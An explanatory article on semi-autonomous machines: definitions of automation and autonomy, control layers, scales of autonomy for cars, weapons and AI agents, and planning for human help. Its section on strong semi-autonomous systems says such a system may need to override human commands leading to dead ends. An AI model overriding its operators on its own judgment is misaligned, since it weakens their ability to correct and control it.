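# Semi-autonomous systems: machines that decide for themselves while people keep part of the control

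## What automation, autonomy and semi-autonomy mean

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that makes some decisions itself during operation, including decisions about events nobody planned for, while a person, the operator, keeps direct control over part of the process. Some farm and rescue robots, spacecraft, aircraft, road vehicles and, more recently, software agents are semi-autonomous. Direct control means that the operator chooses the machine's actions, such as turning a joint or closing a gripper. Setting the machine a goal or watching it work is a looser kind of involvement.

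The word "semi-autonomous" draws on two older terms, automation and autonomy, and engineers have not agreed on the boundaries between them. NIST, the US standards institute, once worked with a committee on a glossary meant partly to merge similar terms and resolve conflicting ones. *Automation, Autonomy, and Semi-Autonomy*, a short essay by Norris and Patterson (2019), gives a working definition of how automated, autonomous and semi-autonomous machines relate to one another. The two engineers drew the definition from their own theory and practice in robotics, and offered it to start a conversation that might lead to a standard.

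### A tree across the track

Suppose a farm robot carries crates along a track to a barn every morning. It has wheels, cameras and an arm for loading. One night, a storm brings down a tree across the track.

An automated robot follows steps and responds to conditions in ways its designers fixed in advance. If they wrote a rule for obstacles, the robot follows it by braking, sounding a horn and waiting for somebody to come. Automated machines can still be complex. In *Autonomous systems*, a discussion piece from the engineering company ABB, Gamer and Isaksson give the example of anti-lock brakes and stability control in ordinary cars. The algorithms can be intricate, but the input data is highly structured and the range of possible actions is small. For Gamer and Isaksson, autonomy starts with machines like self-driving cars, which have to cope with pedestrians, weather, erratic drivers and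 random objects that their programmers may not have thought of.

A fully autonomous robot deals with the tree without human help. It detects the trunk, marks the track as closed on its map, then finds and drives another route to the barn that nobody planned in advance. This behavior fits the definition in *Autonomous Systems* (Watson and Scheidt, 2005), a survey of work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which describes autonomous systems as those that can "change their behavior in response to unanticipated events during operation". Later writers, including Gamer and Isaksson, have repeated this definition almost word for word.

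The semi-autonomous robot drives itself to the tree and stops where its arm can reach the trunk. The operator, watching through the robot's cameras, uses a joystick to drag the trunk aside with the arm, and the robot drives on. The machine makes the decisions about driving, while the operator controls the arm. If the track runs between two ditches and there is no other way to the barn, only this one of the three robots delivers the crates.

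Murphy's textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics* (2019) distinguishes automation from autonomy in four ways. Automation executes plans, while autonomy generates them. Automated actions are deterministic, and autonomous actions are non-deterministic. Automation works with signals, such as a voltage from a sensor, while autonomy works with symbols, such as "tree". Finally, automation uses a closed-world model, which is assumed to contain everything relevant, while autonomy uses an open-world model, which allows for things it doesn't contain. For example, a farm robot with a closed-world model of its track has no entry for a tree trunk lying across it. Murphy treats the four distinctions as a blend, so a robot can be close to automation on one and close to autonomy on another.

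An article in eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, holds that automation and autonomy differ only in how closely some outside party supervises the machine, not in what the machine can do. By that definition, a dishwasher that runs for an hour with nobody watching is more autonomous than a research robot that works out a new route with three engineers walking beside it, even though the dishwasher has no means of coping with a surprise. Defining autonomy as an ability is more useful here because it helps predict how a machine will behave when something unexpected happens, such as a tree falling. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, by Antsaklis, gives a third definition, the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty by whatever means. A robot with enough prepared responses could count as highly autonomous by that definition without ever producing a plan of its own.

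### What counts as unexpected

An event is unexpected if neither the designers nor the current plan specified a response to it. In *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots*, Norris and Patterson (2019) set out test courses for robots that work in open terrain. They sort obstacles into static ones such as rocks and trees, dynamic ones such as animals, and negative ones such as holes and bodies of water. They write that the most common response to a single static or dynamic obstacle is to stop or drive round it. A robot that passes those tests already has a response to trees, so the tree on the track is not an unexpected event for that robot. The unexpected event comes when stopping leaves the crates stranded and the ditches prevent the robot from driving round the tree.

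The same problem had far worse consequences for NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which followed a set of control rules during its descent. According to the accident review that Watson and Scheidt cite, those rules shut down the engines before the craft reached the surface, because sensors in the landing legs gave a brief false signal of touchdown. The craft also had altimeter data that would have exposed the signal as false, but no rule connected the two because the engineers had not anticipated the case. Watson and Scheidt argue more generally that rules of the form "if A is true, then do B" have to cover the ways in which a machine's subsystems can interact, and that the number of combinations grows so quickly with the machine's complexity that no team can reason through them all.

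Agility is the ability to keep succeeding when circumstances change, whether or not anyone expected the change. It differs from autonomy because a longer list of rules can make a machine more agile without making it autonomous. A purely automated farm robot, for example, can be agile when it meets changes its designers foresaw. Agility is difficult to measure.

### Three layers of control

Producing a new plan takes time, and a moving machine cannot always wait. Watson and Scheidt give the example of a spacecraft that is carrying out a plan to photograph one object when its sensors detect a more interesting one. It must quickly replace the old plan while staying stable. Planning programs usually search for the best plan given all the known resources and constraints, and the computation required can grow so steeply with the size of the problem that the search cannot run inside a real-time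 control loop. The usual solution is to run several loops at once, at different speeds. Watson and Scheidt describe this approach as almost ubiquitous by 2005 in machines from underwater vehicles to exploratory spacecraft.

The fastest loop is reaction, which works in seconds. It reads the sensors and drives the motors under hard time limits to keep the machine stable and safe. On the farm robot, this loop applies the brakes. One of its classic functions is "safing", in which the controller regularly tests whether the machine's readings are within an acceptable range and, if they aren't, immediately commands a known safe state. Safing needs no diagnosis. Because it tests the machine's own readings, it can catch a kind of event nobody imagined, as long as the event pushes some reading out of range. The resulting pause may be bad for the mission, but it gives slower reasoning time to work.

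The plan execution layer is above the reaction layer and works on a scale of minutes. It steps through a planned sequence of states, checks progress against sensor data, and gives the reaction layer its targets. It can also handle events that the designers foresaw, but only with contingency plans prepared in advance, each with its own trigger. For example, if the farm robot has an instruction to take the lower track whenever the upper one is closed, this layer can carry it out. By the definitions above, this layer is automation, however sophisticated its plans are.

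Replanning is the slowest loop in Watson and Scheidt's scheme and runs on a scale of hours. It combines explicit models of the machine and its surroundings with reports from the execution layer to determine whether a new plan is needed. Only this layer can handle an event that has no existing response. Their example is a vehicle that needs the best route to its pick-up point, though a farm robot today would search its map much faster than that.

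A range sensor detects the tree trunk, and the reaction layer stops the wheels. The execution layer has no contingency plan that fits, so it requests a new plan from the planner above it. The planner searches the map, finds the field edge, and sends down a new sequence, which the execution layer turns into targets for the motors.

The chain breaks if the planner's models cannot represent what has happened or include no action that would help. A planner that models only routes cannot plan to move the tree. Watson and Scheidt prefer to solve this by replacing rules with models of how each component behaves, both when it works and when it fails. The controller infers the machine's current state, then derives commands to bring it to the desired state. Such a controller could in principle have checked the lander's leg signal against its altimeter. The designer no longer has to work out every interaction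 beforehand, but the machine has to do so while it runs, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of subsystems. As of 2005, engineers had achieved this kind of control only in a very limited way.

Watson and Scheidt note that a ground vehicle can often suspend active control while it computes, whereas a machine in the air, under water or in space generally needs active control to stay stable. Their other example is the New Horizons probe, which in 2005 was still awaiting its launch towards Pluto. A signal between Pluto and Earth would take up to four hours each way. During the flyby, the traditional responses to a fault might be wrong, and no operator could step in. Where an operator can step in, that person takes over part of the work. On the farm, that part is the arm, for which the robot's own layers have no plan.

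### Rival uses of "semi-autonomous"

Norris and Patterson's test plan lists three modes of control: manual, autonomous, and "semi-autonomous/tele-operated". Teleoperation is control from a distance, and it can leave the machine no decisions at all. The third label therefore covers both a robot that an operator steers the whole way and one that drives itself and leaves only its arm to the operator. Grouping them may be harmless for a test engineer, since both robots depend on a radio link and a person at the other end. But it is of little use for studying how robots respond to unforeseen events, because the operator of the first robot makes every decision.

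According to the Verification Body of Knowledge's *Semi-autonomous* entry, roboticists use the word in two senses. In the first, a robot is semi-autonomous if it can recognise that it has reached conditions in which it cannot work and then ask for outside help. In the second, the operator has defined specific points at which the robot gives up control. For example, a farmer might specify that the robot hands over at every road crossing. The second kind of robot is easier to build because it doesn't need to estimate its own limits, but it has no arranged handover if a tree falls across its path between two crossings. The first kind could call for help at the tree if it judges its limits correctly.

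Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, uses "semi-autonomous" for robots that work alone for a time, then stop and wait for a human command before they continue. Engineers also call this having a human "in the loop". An example is the Patriot antimissile system, which can select a target by rules that people have set but does not fire until its operator confirms. Nahavandi contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who watches a machine that can finish the job alone and who can override it. For example, the Phalanx gun on warships finds, tracks and engages threats once it is active, and its supervisor has an abort button. Neither person chooses the machine's movements, and the Patriot operator only gives or withholds permission. That is much less control than moving an arm by joystick, so Nahavandi's sense of "semi-autonomous" is broader than the one defined at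 the outset.

According to the article in eVTOL News, no single task is ever "partially" autonomous, and what people call partial autonomy is a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. This describes the farm robot fairly well, because driving and operating the arm are separate tasks. It works less well when a person and a machine share a task.

### Shared, traded and supervisory control

An operator and a machine can divide work in several ways. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time. For example, the operator swings the trunk aside while the robot keeps its grip tight and its wheels braced. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) describe a surgical example in *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter on controlling robots at a distance. Researchers have proposed robots that sense the beating of the heart and add that motion to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon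 can operate as if the heart were still.

In traded control, the robot and the operator take turns, and each change of control is a handover. The robot drives to the tree, the operator alone controls the arm until the track is clear, and then the robot drives again.

In supervisory control, the operator tells the machine what to achieve, and the machine handles the moment-to-moment control, sensing and correcting without waiting for the next command. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of NASA's Mars rovers. Signals take minutes to arrive, so the operator sets the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. A farm operator who tells the robot to clear the track and carry on is also using supervisory control. If she can only give such instructions, the arrangement is not semi-autonomous in the strict sense, because she has no direct control. It becomes semi-autonomous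 when she can also control the robot's arm directly.

The idea came out of work on remote manipulation in the 1960s, when the prospect of handling objects on the Moon from Earth made signal delay a practical problem. William Ferrell, at MIT, had found that people could manipulate objects remotely despite the delay, which others had thought impossible, but only slowly. Operators moved a little, waited to see the result, and moved again. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit "capable of making limited decisions of its own" but with a supervisor at home base.

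McCandlish (1966), a student of Thomas Sheridan's, had already tried a version of this in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. McCandlish imagined the operator as a supervisor who gives complex instructions to a machine, which either carries them out or requests more. In the more modest experiment, the operator used two knobs to move a pair of fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and place it in a hole. Three short programs could take over the delicate parts: grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. While a program ran, the operator's movement commands had no effect. Control returned to the operator when the program finished or when the operator switched it off early.

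Two people did the task with and without these programs, once with no delay and once with a delay of 12.8 seconds. With the delay, the programs cut the average number of commands per run from about 30 to about 20 for one subject and from about 24 to about 16 for the other. McCandlish used the number of commands to measure how much attention the task demanded, and both subjects said the programs made the delayed task much easier. The programs did not make it faster, as one subject needed about 207 seconds with them and 210 without, while the other needed 286 with them and 230 in earlier runs without. With no delay, the programs increased the completion time by roughly half, which irritated both subjects. Errors did not differ significantly in either condition. The experiment is weak evidence because it involved only two subjects and a block on a screen. The programs were also automation, fixed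 in advance, so the experiment tested how people and machines hand control back and forth more than how a machine responds to surprise.

In a later review, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan nevertheless saw advantages for supervisory control even without delay, when the machine must react faster than a distant operator can, for instance to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object. McCandlish's block-moving task required few such reactions. By 1983 the approach had spread well beyond space. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found supervisory control in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, and robots that inspect and handle equipment in the deep ocean.

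Niemeyer and colleagues order these methods by how much autonomy the machine needs, from direct control, which needs the least, through shared control to supervisory control, which needs the most. They add that in practice most systems combine parts of all three.

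## The view that semi-autonomy is the middle of a scale

Niemeyer and colleagues assume that autonomy comes in degrees when they order control methods by how much of it each one needs. On this view, semi-autonomy is anything between full human control and full autonomy.

The farm robot shows why many engineers find this view natural. Its owner might start by steering it entirely with a joystick. Later she might let it suggest a route round the fallen tree, then let it drive the route once she approves, and eventually let it set off unless she objects within ten seconds. Each change moves a little work from her to the robot, and it would be hard to say which one made the robot autonomous. The differences still matter in practice, because a robot that needs approval has to wait at the tree until she answers her phone, while one with the ten-second rule can go on without her. Buyers, engineers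 and regulators therefore need a way to specify which kind of robot they mean.

### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for objects, recover them and handle equipment. The report already used the term "semiautonomous systems". Many undersea jobs differ every time, so fixed automation could not do them, and nobody in 1978 could build a robot that would do them alone, so designers had to decide how much to leave to the computer.

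Sheridan and Verplank set out ten answers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and most later writers use that version. In outline:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
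5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The steps between levels are unequal, so the numbers only give an order, and level 8 is not twice as autonomous as level 4. If the owner is asleep and doesn't respond, the robot waits at level 5 but drives off at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the robot acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in what the owner hears about it.

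The scale also leaves out how hard a decision was. It measures only how much say the person has, which is narrower than autonomy in the sense of coping with the unexpected. Anti-lock brakes are automation, but they rank near the top because they act without asking the driver. A planner that finds a new route and then waits for approval is at level 5, even though it may have solved a problem that nobody foresaw.

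### A level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out actions, whereas designers can also automate the work that precedes a choice. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own level, from low to high, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

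The farm robot has two quite different profiles, one for driving and one for dealing with the trunk:

| Function | Driving to the barn | Dragging the trunk aside |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the robot scans the track | Medium: the robot supplies pictures and the operator chooses where to look |
| Analysing it | High: the robot locates itself and detects obstacles | Low: the operator judges how the trunk is lying |
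| Deciding | High: the robot chooses its path and speed | Low: the operator chooses each movement |
| Acting | High: the robot steers and brakes | Low: the operator moves the arm by joystick, and the robot only converts her movements into joint angles |

A robot's autonomy can also differ between functions within one task. For example, one robot might scan the field and work out where the tree is, while its operator chooses the route and steers. With another robot, the operator might find the tree and mark it on the map, while the robot chooses the route and drives. If each function counts equally, both robots have the same average level of autonomy. When the radio link fails, the first robot stops because it no longer receives commands. The second keeps driving on an old map and may run into a tree that fell after the operator last looked. This difference can be predicted from the robots'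 levels of autonomy on each function, but not from the average.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also meant the model as a design tool. They proposed that designers choose a provisional level of automation for each function, then test how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation and skills, among other things. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision. A high level can be reasonable for gathering and analysing information in a dangerous job if the equipment is reliable, but they advised a lower level for decisions where a mistake could be disastrous. A system with highly automated sensing and little automated decision-making can therefore be a deliberate design rather than an unfinished version of full autonomy.

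### ALFUS and the washing machine

The US government had a more practical need for levels because its agencies were buying robots. In July 2003, NIST hosted a workshop to begin a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). According to NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003), the Army needed definitions it could write into the requirements for its Future Combat Systems programme. The participants brought several competing scales, but none won general agreement.

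The participants agreed that a washing machine should not count as highly autonomous, although a scale based only on human involvement would place it near the top. They therefore discussed measuring autonomy as a vector, a list of separate scores. One proposal scored the complexity of the task, the machine's ability to adapt to its environment, and the level of human interaction. The finished NIST framework kept much the same structure, with axes for mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. A washing machine scores high on independence and low on the other two axes.

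The same workshop shows why people still use single numbers. Some participants preferred named modes because numbers suggest equal steps. Others replied that soldiers relate to numbers better, and the group settled on a simple scale up to 10 for general use, backed by a detailed scale for engineers. Another suggestion was not to treat human and robot involvement as fractions that add up to one, since a well-designed interaction might make the whole system more capable. This is an early form of the objection that levels hide how much person and machine depend on each other.

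### Driving levels

The best-known levels are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six, numbered 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. The levels are based on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking and watching the road from moment to moment, and on who takes over when the system can no longer perform it.

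At Level 0, the person drives. At Level 1, a system takes over either steering or speed for a sustained period. At Level 2, which SAE calls "partial driving automation", it does both while the driver watches the road and stays ready to correct it. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also works only under certain conditions, but it needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe state itself. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) describes Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems", so the main boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the person may stop watching the road.

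An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, and one car can offer features at different levels. SAE also assigns roles according to the system's design, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

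SAE discourages the word "autonomous" for two reasons. First, roboticists used it for systems that can make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but popular use stretched it to cover almost any automated vehicle, so it can hide a car's dependence on outside data or help. Second, autonomy in law also means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

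J3016 distinguishes direct control from advice. If a person at a distance advises a driverless car on how to get past an obstruction, SAE calls this remote assistance, and the car is still driving itself. If the person steers or brakes in real time, SAE calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation. By the same distinction, a farm operator who tells the robot to use the field edge is assisting it, while one who steers it there by joystick is driving it.

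Regulators now use these levels to set legal requirements. According to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*, a Chinese standard due to take effect on July 1, 2027 covers vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, because the driver at that level may have to do so.

The levels may be changing. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how J3016 has evolved and what its critics object to. The edition described here dates from April 2021. A revision of the joint international version began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists "SAE J3016-2026" among the topics for a working group meeting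 in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, so a new edition is probably out or close to release.

### Weapons and the choice of target

The US Department of Defense separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by one decision, the selection of targets. Under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, a weapon is semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

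A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets by itself, alert the operator to them, time its shot and steer itself to the target after launch. A homing missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it in flight. The Phalanx gun is autonomous, rather than semi-autonomous, when it selects the targets itself.

In the four-function model, the directive's test for semi-autonomy depends on one part of the third function, the decision about whom or what to attack, and allows high automation everywhere else. This gives the department a clear test for a moral and legal question. But a missile that does nearly everything and a gun that does very little can both count as semi-autonomous, so the label does not mark the middle of a scale. The label also affects oversight, because senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before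 use, while most semi-autonomous ones need no such review.

### Levels for AI agents

Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have again used scales of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's abilities. To show this, the paper keeps the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request the same, and varies only how the work is divided between the user and the agent. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative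 AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an "operator" who plans the research, opens the reports and finds the data, while the agent suggests search terms, writes summaries on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a "collaborator". The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and the two divide the tasks. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip it. The user can also take over the agent's work at any time, for instance if the agent keeps repeating a search.

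At level 3, the user is a "consultant". The agent plans and does the research, asking the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same levels to judge risk inside companies, describes the user at level 4 as an "approver" whom the agent involves only when specified risks require approval, and the user at level 5, the highest, as an "observer" who can only monitor.

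Direct control fades out between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is the clearest case of semi-autonomy in the strict sense, since the agent makes decisions and the user does part of the work by hand. Feng and colleagues use the word more loosely, for an agent that seeks feedback at regular intervals. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue with four levels of its own, applies the term to an application that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, even if the confirmation is a single click.

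Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from ability. By their definition, an agent that could solve an unforeseen problem but must ask before every step has low autonomy, while a calculator program that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, although it can do almost nothing. The drawback is that their levels show what an agent is permitted to do but not whether it will cope with a surprise, which also depends on its abilities. They propose that developers evaluate autonomy and ability separately.

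*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) splits permission further, into the authority to carry out a task, divide it into smaller tasks, start it, and change the terms of the collaboration. Its five levels depend on which of these an AI has. The same AI can have different levels in different tasks. The paper also maps its levels onto Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which is still a common reference point after nearly fifty years.

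### Antsaklis's measure

All these scales assign levels by description. Antsaklis proposes a quantity instead. Autonomy here is relative to certain goals, G, and certain uncertainties, U. A system has it if it can reach every goal, whatever those uncertainties bring, with no outside help. If M_G is a measure of the goals and M_U a measure of the uncertainties, then the level of autonomy L is

L = M_G × M_U

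An airport train and a self-driving car may both have the goal of taking passengers from one point to another. The train runs on rails that nobody is likely to cross, while the car has to deal with pedestrians, weather and other drivers. A car that succeeds has more autonomy than the train because it reaches a similar goal under more uncertainty. Cruise control also gains autonomy if engineers make it work on steeper roads, and it gains more if they add the goal of keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

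Antsaklis also gives a version based on help. Let M_I measure the outside interventions that the system needs. Antsaklis assumes that M_I × M_U = 1, so that a system which needs less help can cope with proportionally more uncertainty. Replacing M_U with 1/M_I gives

L = M_G / M_I

Suppose a simple thermostat needs four adjustments a day to keep a house comfortable, and a smart thermostat needs one. If the number of adjustments is a fair measure of intervention, the smart thermostat is four times as autonomous.

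The formula works best when two systems share the same goals and one can handle everything the other can and more. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison becomes harder when the goals differ. Suppose one robot carries crates through snow, while another carries crates and picks apples, but only in fine weather. They have no definite ranking until somebody decides how much working in snow matters relative to picking apples. The assumption linking help to uncertainty is also doubtful. Two robots might each need help once a week, one in a tidy warehouse and the other on a stormy hillside. They need the same amount of intervention but handle different amounts of uncertainty, so the product cannot be 1 for both.

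The level of autonomy also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Antsaklis observes that a car and its driver together can have a high level of autonomy, while the car without the driver has a lower one. On the farm, the semi-autonomous robot fails on its own when a tree blocks a track between two ditches. The robot and its operator together reach the barn without outside help, which the fully autonomous robot cannot do on that track. The semi-autonomous robot may therefore be in the middle of the scale while the robot and operator together are above a machine that works alone.

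### The all-or-nothing objection

In the eVTOL News article *Coming to Terms*, Newman (2020) defines autonomy by supervision and rejects levels of autonomy altogether. Newman argues that for any given task, either somebody supervises the machine or nobody does. Supervision requires a person who is both able and willing to intervene. Somebody who watches but cannot intervene is only an observer, so the machine is autonomous. It is also autonomous if a person could intervene but isn't watching.

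A designer therefore cannot build autonomy into a machine. Newman writes that "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy". The same drone might take off, fly a simple route and land unsupervised in good weather, but have a supervisor for a harder task or in a storm. So Newman sorts the flight into supervised and unsupervised tasks. This helps anyone planning to give one operator many drones, because it identifies the tasks that will need the operator's attention.

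Sorting by task works for the farm robot, but less well where two parties control one movement. In a car with lane centring, a motor and a driver can both turn the steering wheel at the same time, and the car's wheels follow the sum of their efforts. An engineer can adjust the motor's contribution by any amount. Newman would call this arrangement supervised at every setting because the driver can always intervene, so the label would be the same whether the motor nudges the steering wheel faintly or turns it firmly.

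Newman does allow degrees, but recommends calling them "levels of automation", with autonomy as the highest level. Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps could be described that way almost unchanged, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary.

A more substantial disagreement concerns a driver who falls asleep with adaptive cruise control on. Under Newman's rule, the car is now operating autonomously because nobody is watching, while under SAE's rule it is still at Level 1 and the driver is neglecting a job. SAE's rule serves a regulator better because it can be applied before the car leaves the factory, and it doesn't give a simple speed controller a higher level because the driver failed to pay attention. The advantage of Newman's rule is that it reflects the fact that no one is checking the machine at that moment.

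The objection depends mainly on defining autonomy as the absence of supervision. If autonomy is instead the ability to respond to unanticipated events, it can vary within a single task. For example, one farm robot can find a way round a closed track, while another can also recognise that a flood has made its map useless and explore until it finds dry ground. Newman's rule puts both in the same class because they drive unsupervised, but the second can keep working in conditions that would stop the first.

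## The view that a semi-autonomous system must plan for human help

Levels of autonomy describe how a person and a machine divide the work. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, instead defines a system as semi-autonomous if it can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to step in before it can reach its goal. The label therefore depends on the job as well as the machine. A Roomba robot vacuum may be autonomous when cleaning one uncluttered floor, but it is semi-autonomous if the job includes the floor above, because it cannot climb stairs.

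Zilberstein gives three reasons why a machine might need a person. The person may see or understand the situation better, may be able to do things the machine cannot, or may do the same things more skilfully, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. Zilberstein's definition is broader than the strict one, which requires direct control, because it also counts carrying a Roomba upstairs or sending a rover new instructions as help. But transferring control must be a normal part of the work, so the definition excludes accident-prevention systems in cars, which take over only for a moment in an emergency.

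### Plans with and without people

Zilberstein researches automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions. The paper's main distinction is between machines that account for human help when planning and those that do not.

A type I system plans as if it were the only actor in the world. A Roomba, for example, may not plan for the possibility that somebody could carry it to another floor. If its wheels meet too much resistance, NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars may stop, report to Earth and wait for instructions. When it detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode" while engineers assess the situation and write a new plan. A type I system may detect that it cannot continue alone, but it cannot determine whether a person could help it reach its goal. Zilberstein suggests that many machines described as autonomous are actually type I systems.

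A type II system includes possible human actions in its planning, along with the uncertainty about them. A Roomba's plan could be as simple as texting its owner "please move me to floor 2" and waiting. This kind of planning can affect a machine's choices long before it needs help. Suppose the farm robot can take a short track through a wood with no phone signal or a longer one past the farmhouse. A type I robot takes the short track and cannot reach anybody when it gets to the fallen tree. A type II robot may take the longer one because help is available there. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, make the same argument about robots in office buildings, which can get lost and need somebody to tell them where they are. A robot that doesn't account for who is in which office may choose a shorter route where nobody is available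 to help.

The idea of planning for human help predates 2015. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues had described plans for robots in places too complex or risky to explore alone. These plans specify when a robot should request a supervisor's attention or hand over control.

Type II systems handle unexpected events poorly because they can only plan for the kinds of help in their models. Curiosity's safe mode needs no such model because the engineers decide what kind of help the rover needs. A type II machine would therefore benefit from keeping a general call for help as a fallback.

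### Live states, dead ends and strong systems

A machine that depends on people must stay in a state where they can still help it. Zilberstein calls a state a dead end if the system can no longer reach its goal from there, even with human help. Every other state is a live state. A Mars rover in safe mode keeps its battery charged and its radio working, which keeps it in a live state. If the battery runs flat and the rover cannot recharge it, the rover has reached a dead end.

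Some live states are poor places to wait. A farm robot standing in a rising stream is in a live state as long as somebody could still drive it out, but the water may soon make that impossible. A safe state is one where the robot can wait without losing the chance to finish, such as on dry ground beside the stream.

Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a safe state, even when people are slow to respond, and weak if it does not. This guarantee assumes that the operator cannot neglect the machine forever, and it holds only for a particular set of goals and a particular model of human behavior. A realistic model has to include delays and mistakes, so a strong system may need to override human commands that lead to dead ends, such as a command to drive into deep water, and take idle actions to gain time.

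These labels do not rank machines by safety. By definition, a type I system cannot be strong, because it has no model of human help and cannot use its own reasoning to guarantee a live state. Its designers may still be able to use knowledge the machine lacks to prove that it will maintain a live state. A rover with a well-tested safe mode could be safer than a strong system whose model of its operator is wrong.

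### Planning when results are uncertain

Zilberstein uses Markov decision processes, or MDPs, as a representative way to describe these planning problems. An MDP lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probability that it leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. When the machine has a goal to reach, the best policy is usually the one with the lowest average total cost, and it satisfies the equation

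V(s) = min over a of [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the average cost of reaching the goal from state s, C(s,a) is the cost of taking action a there, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The equation says that V(s) equals the cost of the best action in s plus the average cost of reaching the goal from wherever that action leads. A program can start with guesses for V and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

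An MDP assumes that the current state is known. This is rarely true of a human operator's attention, so researchers often use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the machine receives only imperfect clues about the state. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every new clue. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) gives the example of a sensor that judges a driver's fatigue correctly 75% of the time. If the driver is equally likely to be alert or tired, one "alert" reading raises the probability of alertness to 75%. A second raises it to 90% if the sensor's errors are independent and the driver's condition has not changed. A POMDP policy must specify an action for every belief, which makes it much harder to compute than a policy for an MDP of the same size.

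### A route and a handover

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies these ideas to a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. The driver can drive anywhere but may be reading or distracted when the car needs to hand over control. Its solution plans the route at one level and the handover at another.

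The upper level plans from one intersection to the next. Its state records where the car is and who is in control, which can be the driver, the car, or nobody if the car has parked at the roadside. To minimise travel time, the planner chooses a road and who should drive next at each intersection, so the same plan covers both the route and when a person takes control.

The lower level is a POMDP that works second by second. It tracks the time left for the handover, the last message to the driver, how long ago the car sent it, and the driver's probable state of attention. At each step it can send a message, stay silent or abort. Messages carry different penalties because a continuous alarm is effective but unpleasant, while a blinking light is less unpleasant but easier to miss. The handover attempt ends in success, failure or an abort.

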